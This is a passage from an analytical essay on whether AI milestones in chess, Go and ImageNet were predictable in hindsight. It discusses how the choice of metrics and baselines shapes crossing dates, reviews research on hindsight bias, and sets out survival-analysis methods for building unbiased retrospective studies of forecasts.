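The labels are still changing. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) proposed another corrected score, which drops the 3,163 of 50,000 pictures for which their raters could confirm no label. In the most thorough revision so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated the share of wrong labels at 0.3%.

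On the new labels, EVA-02, the best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, scores 91.4%, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scores 77.6%. These scores look worse than those of 2022 only because the test is different. Nobody seems to have measured human accuracy against the new labels, so the labels can't yet be used to set a separate crossing date. In an earlier trial on disputed pictures, trained annotators accepted the answer of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about half the time, which suggests that a reliable human baseline has become hard to obtain.

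### A game, a match, a rating or the title

Chess has at least four candidate dates. Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996 and a match in 1997, but according to AI Impacts, the best program's rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006. No computer has held the world title, because only people can compete for it. Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer champion made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing.

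The average answer in the Edmonton poll of 1989 was 2005, eight years after the match but only one year before the date based on ratings. The match is the right comparison because the question was about defeating the world champion. But a historian who printed the average beside a graph of ratings could make the group look almost perfectly accurate, and few readers would know that the comparison was wrong.

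A graph of ratings also depends on the choice of scale. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, had argued that chess programs improved linearly, by about 50 Elo points a year. Readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten replied that the data can't settle this, because one can rescale the ratings without changing anything they predict.

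Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should collect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with a 100-point Elo lead has an expected score of 64%. Felten's ExpElo scale converts each Elo rating R to X = 10^(R/400). Player A's expected score against player B is then X_A / (X_A + X_B), the same as under Elo. But a program that gains 50 Elo points every year multiplies its ExpElo by 1.33 every year, so its progress is linear in Elo and exponential in ExpElo.

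The rescaling can greatly change a forecast of the crossing date, even though the program passes the champion on the same day on both scales. Suppose a program rises from 2400 to 2450 in a year and the champion stands at 2800. A straight line through the Elo ratings reaches the champion in another seven years, while a straight line through the ExpElo ratings takes 26. A historian who already knows the crossing date can pick whichever scale brings the straight-line forecast closer to it.

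One safeguard is to try several scales. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet and found no jump of more than ten years, whether it used the error rate, the logarithm of that rate or its inverse.

### Which Go player, and how many stones

The crossing date for Go depends on which of AlphaGo's three best-known opponents is used as the human baseline. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. These dates span only nineteen months, but the choice between them changes which forecaster looks best. Yamashita predicted 2015 and Hsu predicted 2017, so each was a year out by the Lee Sedol match, but Yamashita was exactly right by the first date and Hsu by the last.

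Grace, who prefers 2017, points out that winning a short match against Ke Jie does not prove that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Her argument therefore also uses a later 2017 version, which beat the May 2017 version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later version should beat him more than half the time. This assumes that strength carries over between opponents as it does in the Elo system, which seems reasonable, and 11% is a very low threshold for a program that had just won all three games against him.

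The trend before AlphaGo is less secure than the dates, because the games behind it are hard to compare. The graph on computer-go.info treats the ratings of different countries and servers as nearly interchangeable and assumes that a handicap stone means the same at every level. It counts one amateur grade as one stone, one professional grade as a third of a stone, and a handicap of n stones as n − ½. Zen's four-stone win over a top professional in March 2012 therefore becomes a gap of three and a half stones. If the gap closed by one stone a year, the program would draw level in September 2015, whereas counting the full four stones gives March 2016. Depending on how they counted that half stone, an analyst could match the projection to AlphaGo's games against either the European champion or Lee Sedol.

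By the same conversion, the European champion, a 2-dan professional, was two and a third stones weaker than a 9-dan professional, the highest rank. At the old pace, a program would have needed more than two years to close that gap, but AlphaGo closed it in five months. The choice of opponent therefore makes little difference to AlphaGo's crossing date, but it would have made a large difference to a forecast extrapolated from the earlier trend.

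Hardware adds another choice, because the same graph shows programs on two-core laptops beside AlphaGo on 1,202 processors. Plotting the strongest program on any machine shows when a machine would win, and the curve rises steeply at the end. Holding the hardware fixed produces a gentler rise that more closely reflects how fast the programming improved. Both approaches are valid, but a forecast based on one is hard to test fairly against results from the other.

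### The same problem in current benchmarks

People now forecast AI progress from newer measures, which their designers revise every year or two. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record up to August 2026 to check whether scores from successive versions belong on one trend line. His main example is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task.

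METR has published two versions, 1.0 and 1.1, and seven of the systems in Costa's sample have a score on both. He fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β · log₂(old horizon).

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and the rate of growth stays the same. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a trend that doubles every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one. From the same starting value, the trend would reach a target five doublings away after about 25 months instead of 30, even though the AI systems are the same.

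The slope is estimated from only seven systems, and leaving out one at a time gives values from 1.126 to 1.275. The calculation also treats the old scores as if they contained no error. It would be unwise to treat the third decimal as meaningful, but the direction was the same in every version tried.

Costa's second example compares MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models that have taken both. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores depends on the scale used. In plain percentages it is 1.312, so a model that is ten points ahead on the old exam is about thirteen ahead on the new one. The slope is 1.984 on a logarithmic scale, 0.976 on the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and 1.043 on the similar probit scale. An analyst could therefore use the same six models to report either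 that the gaps between models are much wider on the new exam or that they are about the same on both.

The four slopes are in different units, so the range from 0.976 to 1.984 is not a margin of error around one true value. The logit and probit scales suit percentages better because they account for the limits at 0% and 100%, but Costa does not think either is uniquely correct. A slope near one also does not prove that the exams are interchangeable. MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, and with so few models he could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of one. He estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, if the scores were as noisy and as spread out as they are now.

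### Choices that somebody made beforehand

Some of these choices are principled. Felten defended Elo on the ground that Arpad Elo had proposed it, and chess officials had adopted it, long before anyone argued about the pace of AI. The US Chess Federation also divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide, so people were already treating equal steps in Elo as equal steps in skill. A reader replied that chess results only rank players and that any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess but thought other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

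It is easier to check a metric's history than to settle whether it is a natural measure. A metric is much less suspect if people were already using it and had named it as the target before the crossing, because nobody can then have picked it in hindsight to get a favorable date.

By this test the 2015 ImageNet crossing does better than its thin human baseline might suggest. Top-5 error had been a standard measure in the contest from the start, and Russakovsky and colleagues published the 5.1% human figure in September 2014, five months before a program passed it. Karpathy also gave 5.1% as the best human result on the website he built for the human test. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore passed a mark that others had set. But the mark was so recent that it doesn't help in judging whether anyone in 2011 could have predicted the date of the crossing.

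Multi-label accuracy fails the test for 2015 because nobody had yet measured human performance that way. It mostly passes for 2022, since Shankar and colleagues had published both the metric and the human result two years earlier, although Vasudevan and colleagues corrected some labels in between. ImageNet therefore has two defensible crossing dates, and a forecast about one crossing should not be judged by the date of the other. Where several targets existed in advance, such as winning a game and winning a match in chess, the choice between them has to follow the forecaster's wording.

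Even when the target was named in advance, an analyst can still choose the start year and the curve in hindsight. Only an extrapolation published before the event fixes those choices too, so Yamashita's extrapolation for Go, made five years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, is better evidence than any fitted today to the same games. An analyst making a hindcast can at least report the results for every reasonable combination of these choices, not just the one she prefers.

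## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of predictability

Hindsight bias can distort an analyst's judgment of even a single case, because she knows how it turned out. Suppose she lists every milestone that anyone has set, crossed or not, and fixes the metric, the human baseline and the period before she looks at any results. Her sample and measurements would be sound, but if she then asks whether people could have predicted AlphaGo's win, she may be too ready to say yes simply because she knows it happened.

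### One war with four endings

The founding experiments appear in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. One group learned nothing about the outcome. Four other groups read the same account plus a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group. Fischhoff then asked everyone how probable each ending had been, given the account.

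The table gives the average answers of 100 English-speaking students, twenty in each group.

| Ending | Probability from students who knew no outcome | Probability from students who thought this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

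Only one of these endings could have happened, yet the probabilities in the right-hand column add up to 171%. The students were randomly assigned to groups and read the same account apart from the added sentence, so that sentence explains the difference. Three of the four endings were false, but adding them to the account still raised their estimated probabilities.

Fischhoff made six such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. For all 24 reported outcomes, students told that the outcome had happened judged it more probable than students told no outcome did. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. On average, reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If the same held for someone who would have given a program a 20% chance of beating a top Go professional by March 2016, knowing the result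 would raise that figure to about 33%.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter to the students. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Something similar may have happened with Go. In early 2015, the slow progress of Zen and Crazy Stone could have seemed the most important fact about computer Go. A historian writing today would probably start with DeepMind's decision to work on the game.

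Some of the increase could be legitimate learning. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, replacing each one, and gets two of each colour, so the chance that the next is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the estimate should rise, to 57% for a person who began by treating every mix as equally likely. Similarly, AlphaGo's win was evidence that Go was easier for machines than many had thought. A forecaster should use that evidence when predicting when the next milestone will come, but should not assume that an observer in 2014 already had it.

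To separate learning from bias, Fischhoff told another 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Knowing the outcome should then have made no difference, but it raised the probability they gave that outcome in 13 of 16 cases, by 9.2 points on average. The war showed hardly any effect this time, which he attributed to chance. He also asked 94 students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered. Students who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. A historian estimating what computer Go programmers could have expected in 2012 has much the same task as these 94 students.

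### Remembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Beyth tested whether people remember their own forecasts correctly. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

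About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the memory test came two weeks after the forecast and 84% when it came three to six months after, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A line fitted to the typical answers suggests that a student who had given 20% to something that then happened would remember saying about 61%. Recollections of AI forecasts often span much longer periods, such as the nineteen years between Levy's 1986 article and his interview about it.

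The students also forgot how often events had surprised them. They reported that 10% of the events they had originally called impossible took place. But Fischhoff and Beyth found that, of the events the students remembered calling unlikely, the students believed almost none had happened. Someone who remembers their past forecasts this way has little reason to doubt their next one.

This error would occur even in a complete sample. Suppose forecasters gave each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of being crossed by a certain date, and systems crossed 50 of them. The forecasts did not distinguish the milestones that systems would cross from the rest. If the forecasters later remember odds twice as high for the crossed milestones and half as high for the others, they will recall having said 67% for the first group and 33% for the second. A researcher who interviewed them about all 100 would conclude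 that they had known a good deal about which milestones systems would cross.

The real distortion is probably weaker for events that did not happen. Only 57% of Fischhoff and Beyth's students generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had not happened, little more than chance would produce. In the example, if memory changed only the forecasts for crossed milestones, the recalled figures would be 67% and 50%, and the forecasters would still seem to have had some skill.

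### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), divides the bias into three components. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgment, which researchers measure by comparing the recalled answer with the recorded one. Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, which they measure by asking whether any other outcome was possible. Foreseeability is the belief that one knew, or could have known, that the event would happen. Each component affects a different kind of claim about AI.

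Memory can distort an old expectation when someone reports it without a document to support it. This risk applies to Levy's recollection that his line gave 1997 and to Bowling's estimate for Go, which Brundage reported only afterwards. A forecast printed at the time avoids the problem if people consult the original.

A sense of inevitability can distort claims that a trend predicted when a score would cross a threshold. The plotted scores stay the same, but a person who knows they reached the threshold may forget that they could have stopped rising, as about a third of Ott and colleagues' benchmark curves did. Roese and Vohs warn that new tools for visualising data may strengthen hindsight bias, and a graph that ends when the threshold is crossed seems likely to do so.

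Foreseeability concerns a person's own ability to predict an event. Irpan's remark that AlphaGo was not surprising is a claim about foreseeability. He may have been right, but without a forecast from before the announcement, readers cannot tell whether he could have predicted it or only believed so in hindsight.

The components are only partly separate. Roese and Vohs think that a feeling of having known something can make the event itself seem inevitable, though they say there is little evidence on how the components interact. It still helps to consider them separately when checking a claim. Even if Levy remembered his date correctly, we still wouldn't know whether anyone in 1986 had good reason to trust the line.

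According to Roese and Vohs, one cause of the bias is that people find an event more inevitable when they have a good story about its causes. This seems especially relevant to famous AI milestones. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people looking ahead can see how many causes might lead to many outcomes, but when they look back they fix on a single outcome and so neglect the role of chance. The usual story about Deep Blue, that faster hardware eventually overwhelmed Kasparov, gives little weight to his resignation in a drawn position or his blunder in the final game.

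### How large and how reliable the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. The average effect was d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). Here d is the difference between the average judgments with and without knowledge of the outcome, divided by the standard deviation of individual judgments. An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not.

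An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of r = 0.17 and called the effect small. With groups of equal size, an r of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, so the two results are closer than they appear. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people had learned about the outcome, though the figure was zero in some conditions.

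The effect may be smaller for AI milestones than these averages suggest. Both analyses found a large bias for almanac questions, which cover facts such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found a smaller one for real events and case histories. But expertise does not reliably protect against the bias. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 analysis found less bias among experts, but that the 2004 analysis, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation.

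Recent attempts to repeat the original experiments have produced different results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which Fischhoff asked students to ignore what they knew. With 890 participants, they found an effect of d = 0.60, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. They also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) with 608 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40. That experiment was about research findings, which are closer to AI milestones than a colonial war is.

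Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil, in a study also titled *Hindsight Bias*. They preregistered it, publishing their plan beforehand, and found no significant difference between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. Pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12, but the printed confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided that one of the numbers may be a misprint. A public list of replications of Fischhoff's 1975 paper includes another failed replication, by Pinto (2024), but its description is so similar that it may be the same study.

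The size of the bias therefore seems to vary considerably between populations or materials, for unknown reasons. After surveying 351 people who had presented posters at conferences, Hartmut Blank and colleagues similarly concluded in 2026 that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they had expected preregistration to protect researchers from finding their results obvious afterwards, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. The survey relied on people's reports of how expected their results were, without comparing these to their earlier beliefs, so it is weak evidence about the bias itself. It also doesn't make recorded forecasts less valuable, because anyone can check a forecast's date regardless of how its author later feels.

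### Whether an invention was obvious

Judging whether an invention was obvious is much like judging whether an AI milestone was predictable. An invention can receive a US patent only if it would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field when the inventor applied. Judges and jurors must decide this after learning how the invention works.

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiments on hindsight in these decisions. Mock jurors read about a technical field, its existing products and the problem facing an inventor. Some also read one sentence describing the invention that solved the problem. According to Mandel's later summary in *A Nonobvious Comparison*, a solution to a problem about teaching baseball seemed obvious to 34% of the jurors who had not read its description and 71% of those who had. These figures combine the original study with an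 identical one in Mandel's follow-up, *Patently Non-Obvious II*. For a new fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%.

Mandel tried instructions that explained hindsight bias and told jurors to avoid it, as well as two tests that US courts had developed partly to deal with it, but none of these legal safeguards reduced the bias significantly. This fits Fischhoff's finding that people cannot simply ignore an outcome they know. Having people argue for the outcomes that did not occur can reduce the bias. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians gave a reason for each possible diagnosis before judging how likely the correct one had been, which reduced their bias but did not remove it.

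Mandel also explains why people struggle to judge what would have been obvious to someone else. In an experiment he cites, participants tapped the rhythm of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine the taps without it. Someone who knows that neural networks and tree search together beat Lee Sedol may have similar trouble imagining computer Go in 2012, when programmers had tree search but not the networks that AlphaGo later added.

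The parallel with AI forecasting is limited. Mandel's jurors judged whether a solution was obvious, whereas a forecaster has to say when it will arrive, and an idea can be obvious for decades before anyone makes it work. The jurors were also laypeople judging simple products, and they learned both what the solution was and that somebody had found it. Someone who learns only that a machine won at Go in 2016 has much less information. The effects Mandel found are larger than those in other legal experiments, and there is no particular reason to expect effects as large for AI.

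There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged the predictability of an AI milestone with and without knowing its outcome. Applying this research to chess, Go and ImageNet is therefore an inference, though it seems a reasonable one, since researchers have found the bias in subjects as different as medicine, elections and business start-ups. But the experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of how far the bias has shifted opinion about AI, so one cannot correct a retrospective judgment by subtracting ten points.

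### Why AlphaGo can seem both inevitable and unforeseeable

Hindsight bias was stronger for surprising outcomes in Fischhoff's experiments, although one might expect people's memory of being surprised to protect them from it. The less likely an outcome seemed to students who did not know what had happened, the more its estimated probability rose among students who thought it had occurred.

Roese and Vohs argue that surprise can increase or decrease hindsight bias, depending on whether people can explain it. An unexpected result makes people search for a cause. If they find a convincing one, the event comes to seem more inevitable than an ordinary event would. If they fail, they remain surprised, and the difficulty of explaining what happened makes it seem less foreseeable. In studies that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to give ten explanations for an outcome showed less hindsight bias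 than people who had to give two. Those asked for ten apparently took the effort of finding them as a sign that the outcome had been hard to predict.

A large surprise may even reverse the bias. In one class in Fischhoff and Beyth's study, about 60% of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events that did not happen on Nixon's trips. Observers had expected more to come of the trips than did, and Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that students remembered their surprise at what was missing. The reversal was small enough to be due to chance, and Fischhoff and Beyth had not predicted it.

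AlphaGo's success was a surprise, but once DeepMind had described its method, anyone could say that neural networks, a large team and Google's computers were bound to beat the best Go players sooner or later. That explanation may well be correct, but it can make people who were surprised at the time feel that the win had to happen around 2016.

A person can believe that an outcome was inevitable and also that nobody could have foreseen it. Roese and Vohs suggest that a setback can seem more inevitable but less foreseeable in hindsight, because people look for causes but also want to avoid blame. A Go programmer who had said the win was ten years away has a reason to think no one could have known. Bystanders have less to lose and tend to claim they saw an event coming. DeepMind had a different interest, because a win that no expert expected is more impressive.

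People may therefore still disagree about AlphaGo partly because they are answering different questions. If a survey asked "Was AlphaGo's win predictable?", some people would say yes because they think it had to happen, and others because they think they expected it. A researcher could not learn from either belief how accurately anyone in 2012 could have predicted the date of the win. Coulom's guess does show that at least one expert expected a longer wait, because a reporter published it before anyone knew the outcome.

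### The same fault in tests of language models

Researchers who use language models as forecasters face an equivalent problem. They often backtest a model by asking it about a past event, telling it to answer as of a date before the event, and comparing its forecast with the outcome. This is much faster than waiting for new events. But if the model was trained on text written after that date, it may be recalling the answer, because the instruction does not remove what it has learned.

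In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this temporal leakage and argue that it makes many reported results hard to trust. A developer's stated training cutoff may not be exact. A model that can search the web may also find later information, even when the researcher restricts the search to old pages. People update pages without changing their dates, and search engines rank old pages using what people have searched for since. Leakage makes a model look better at forecasting than it is, much as a distorted memory does for a person.

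The choice of questions can leak information too. If a researcher in 2026 includes only questions that already have answers, and one asks whether something will happen by 2030, the answer must be yes. The same pattern occurs in the human forecasting records that Lehmann studied. A model can use it to score well without knowing anything about the event.

Language models have one advantage over people as subjects for a hindcast, because their training data can in principle exclude the outcome. People who followed AlphaGo's match can't forget who won, but a developer could train a model only on text from before 2012 and ask it when a program would beat the best Go players. The researcher would still know the result, though, and by choosing to ask about Go instead of one of the many goals that AI never reached, she would already have let the outcome influence the test.

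## How to build a retrospective study that limits these biases

A researcher can keep outcomes from influencing her choice of milestones by using a list that other people wrote before anyone knew which ones AI systems would reach. She might take every benchmark introduced at one large conference in a given year, or every dated prediction in ten years of a magazine. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, for example, examined the forecasts of MIT's *Technology Review* and judged them poor. Back issues are useful because they preserve forgotten predictions. If the list is too long, she can sample from it at random.

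The researcher should write down the selection rule precisely enough that someone else could apply it to the same volumes and get the same list. Otherwise she may drop goals that now look silly, many of which failed. She should also say what is missing, as Costa did. He froze his record of AI systems on a stated date and named four known systems he had left out, so that nobody would mistake his sample for a complete list. Even a perfect rule yields only published goals, and people may publish mostly goals they expect to reach.

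### Old documents and fixed dates

Next, the researcher takes the metric, human baseline and threshold from documents written before the milestone was reached, and preferably before the forecast was made. For ImageNet, she could judge a forecast from late 2014 against the 5.1% human error rate, but for a 2011 forecast she should record that the milestone had no defined threshold yet. If the old wording fits two events, she keeps both.

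Later accounts of a forecast are no substitute for the original. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) credits the 1995 first edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook with extrapolating chess ratings and correctly predicting that a program would pass Kasparov in 1997. That may be right, but the two accounts of Levy's line differ by three years, so the researcher should check the 1995 page before recording the forecast's error as zero.

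The researcher then computes hindcasts from several earlier dates, such as 2000, 2005 and 2010, using the same dates for every milestone. Starting ten years before each crossing would use the outcome to choose the date, and would leave uncrossed milestones without a starting date.

Testing a forecasting method from a single cut-off date gives weak evidence. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to data from 1970 to 2014 and tested it on data up to 2018. This test covers one technology over four years. Repeating it with cut-offs in 1980, 1990 and 2000 would have shown whether the law also worked from less convenient starting points.

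### Keeping the uncrossed milestones

Twelve experts rated research questions for Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and they ranked how to check forecasts that have only partly resolved among the highest priorities. Statisticians have methods for this, developed largely for medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends.

As before, F is the forecast date, C the date of the study and e the forecast error. The researcher proposes a distribution of errors and calculates how probable it makes the data, which statisticians call the likelihood. A crossed milestone contributes f(e), the density at its error. For an uncrossed one she knows only that the error exceeds C − F, so it contributes S(C − F), the probability of an error that large. If the milestones are independent, the likelihood is the product

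L = ∏ f(eᵢ) × ∏ S(C − Fⱼ),

where i runs over the crossed milestones and j over the uncrossed ones. The distribution that makes L largest fits best.

Take the earlier example of 100 milestones forecast for 2010. By 2015, systems had crossed 25 of them ten years early and 25 on time, and the other 50 remained uncrossed. If p is the share that come early and q the share that come on time, the likelihood is

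p²⁵ × q²⁵ × (1 − p − q)⁵⁰.

The likelihood is largest when p and q are both 25%, which leaves 50% for late or never. Those are the true shares, whereas counting crossings alone gave 50% early and 50% on time. The method still can't divide the last 50% between late and never. Fitting a bell curve would appear to divide it, but only because the fit relies on the assumption that systems eventually cross every milestone.

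If the study adds 100 milestones forecast for 2030, and no system has crossed any of them by 2015, each contributes S(−15), the probability that a crossing comes less than fifteen years early, on time, or late. This probability is one under any distribution with no earlier crossings, so the new milestones leave the best fit unchanged. They show that none of the crossings came fifteen or more years early, but give no information about whether the milestones will be crossed on time.

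The Kaplan-Meier estimate handles such a mixture without assuming any shape for the distribution. The researcher works through the errors from earliest to latest. At each error where a crossing occurred, she counts the milestones that were still uncrossed and still under observation, n, and the number that systems crossed there, d. The share still uncrossed after any error x is then

S(x) = ∏ (1 − d/n), over all errors up to x.

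The 2030 milestones drop out of the count at −15 because the study can't follow them past that point. At −10, systems cross 25 of the remaining 100, which leaves 75%. At zero, they cross 25 of the remaining 75, or one third, which leaves 50%. The curve stops at +5, the longest delay observable by 2015. Milestones forecast for 2020 would stay in the count until −5, so they would help to estimate the share that come ten years early but not the share that come on time. However, a milestone forecast in 2005 for 2010 could not have come ten years early, so it should join the count only at −5.

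This estimate assumes that milestones that drop out would have turned out like those that stayed. If people set harder goals for 2030 than for 2010, the estimate of 25% on time will be wrong for the later group, and the 2015 data would not show the error. Worst-case bounds avoid this assumption by covering every possible outcome for the unknown cases.

| Outcome | Forecast for 2010 | Forecast for 2030 | Both groups together |
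|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 25% | 0–100% | 12.5–62.5% |
| On time | 25% | 0–100% | 12.5–62.5% |
| Late or never | 50% | 0–100% | 25–75% |

Each range for the combined group is 50 percentage points wide because half the cases are unknown. Ranges that wide are not much use, but a study in 2015 could not have narrowed them without assuming that the two groups are alike. She should also avoid reporting an average error, since a single milestone that no system ever crosses makes the average infinite. It is safer to report the share of crossings within two years of the forecast.

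If nobody has tested systems on a benchmark since 2017, researchers know only that no system had crossed the threshold by then, so C for that milestone is 2017. People may have stopped testing because progress stalled. In that case, the milestone would probably have taken longer than those still being tested, and the Kaplan-Meier method would underestimate how long milestones take. Relying on this method alone would be unwise when many benchmarks were abandoned.

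### Alternative specifications and blind coders

When the old documents don't settle choices such as a trend's start year, the researcher should list the reasonable options for each before computing any errors, then run every combination and publish all the results. If 60 of 72 combinations put a hindcast within two years of the crossing, readers can see that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. The 60 results aren't independent, though, since most of them use the same scores.

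Other decisions need judgment, such as whether a vague forecast meant a single game or a match, and people who don't know the outcome should make them. Almost everyone who could code documents about computer Go knows about AlphaGo, but most benchmarks are obscure enough that coders won't know how the scores changed. The researcher can give them only pages written before the crossing and have someone else look up the crossing dates. Two coders should work separately so that she can report how often they disagree. She could also tell some coders a true outcome and others a false one, as Fischhoff did with his students, and measure how much this shifts their decisions.

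### Fifty-three technologies outside AI

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, carried out a large hindcasting study of the kind that AI lacks. They forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and milk, with a model called a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here yₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in yₜ, and nₜ is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so an unexpectedly expensive year raises the expected cost in every later year. A forecast of yₜ therefore starts from its latest value rather than from a line fitted through all past values, and adds the estimated yearly change for each year ahead.

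For each technology, the study took six consecutive years of costs, averaged the five yearly changes, and used that average to forecast costs in every later year with data. It then moved the window forward a year and repeated the process. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for twenty years ahead or less.

The model also predicts how large its own errors should be. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

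τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average yearly change. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 at one year, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this sum, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that shocks in neighbouring years are related. They chose the strength of this relation, 0.63 on their scale, to fit the forecast errors, although averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25. The growth of the errors is therefore a better test of the model than their overall size. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years.

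From 2013, they expected solar panel prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By the same formula, the standard deviation of a ten-year forecast equals roughly seven years of average progress. Even with 33 years of past price changes, a forecaster predicting the year when solar panels would reach some price a decade away should expect to miss by several years.

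### How the technologies got into the sample

Farmer and Lafond found their data through a literature search, "with the principal criterion for selection being availability". Chemicals account for 39 of the 53 technologies, and the chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972. To test whether the mix mattered, they repeatedly removed a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on a few individual technologies, but the test can't detect a bias that affects the whole collection.

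"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record. The 13 included crude oil and also nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This suits a study of improving technologies, but it uses the outcome to select the cases. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which technologies would pass the test, so the published errors may be smaller than that forecaster's would have been. An AI study that copied the method should keep the data series that show no significant improvement.

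Related studies share some of these limits. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law on 51 technologies and found it only slightly better than a simple time trend. They acknowledged that their database was not a representative sample. Their hindcasts also used actual later production figures, which no forecaster would have had. An AI hindcast that uses as an input the computing power DeepMind later used for AlphaGo would have the same advantage.

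Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts for six energy technologies against their costs in 2019. The statistical models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, the opposite of the long-range errors that Farmer and Lafond found. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers cautioned that the study covered a particular period and "correlated energy technologies".

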